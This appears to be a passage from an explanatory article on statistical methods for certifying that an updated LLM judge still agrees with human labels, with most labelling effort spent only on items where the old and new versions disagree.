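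An item counts as 0 and needs no label when both versions of the judge give it the same verdict. The change in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of items on which the versions differ. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Mistral model with another, 93% of the scores stayed the same, so the rate of exact agreement with people can't have changed by more than seven percentage points. An operator who tolerates a change of that size could call it negligible without collecting any labels.

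When the two versions of a yes-or-no judge differ on an item, exactly one of them matches the human label. Suppose they differ on 6% of items and the tolerance is two points. The new version counts as improved if it is right on more than two thirds of those items. If it is right on 80% of them, a well-chosen bet reaches 40 after an average of about 84 labels on those items. A random sample of all the work would need about 1,400 labels to include 84 items on which the versions differ.

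Zhou and colleagues' simulations show a similar saving. Their method needed between 23 and 159 labels per decision when the two versions differed on 15% of 3,000 questions, and between 128 and 1,535 when the answers were free text that differed on every question. Neither their method nor any competing method made a wrong decision across 28,800 replays of real model updates.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the same idea to certify that an update does no harm. The number of labels it needs grows with (ρ/ε)², where ρ is the share of items on which the versions differ and ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of labels. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this method needed 2.9 times as many labels as theirs because it doesn't use a model's predictions to make the estimate more precise.

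An update can improve a judge and still leave its disagreement with human labels too high. With a two-point tolerance, an update that lowers disagreement from 20% to 16% would pass as improved but still exceed the limit. The operator may prefer it to the old version, but it has to pass its own reassurance test before it can work without human review.
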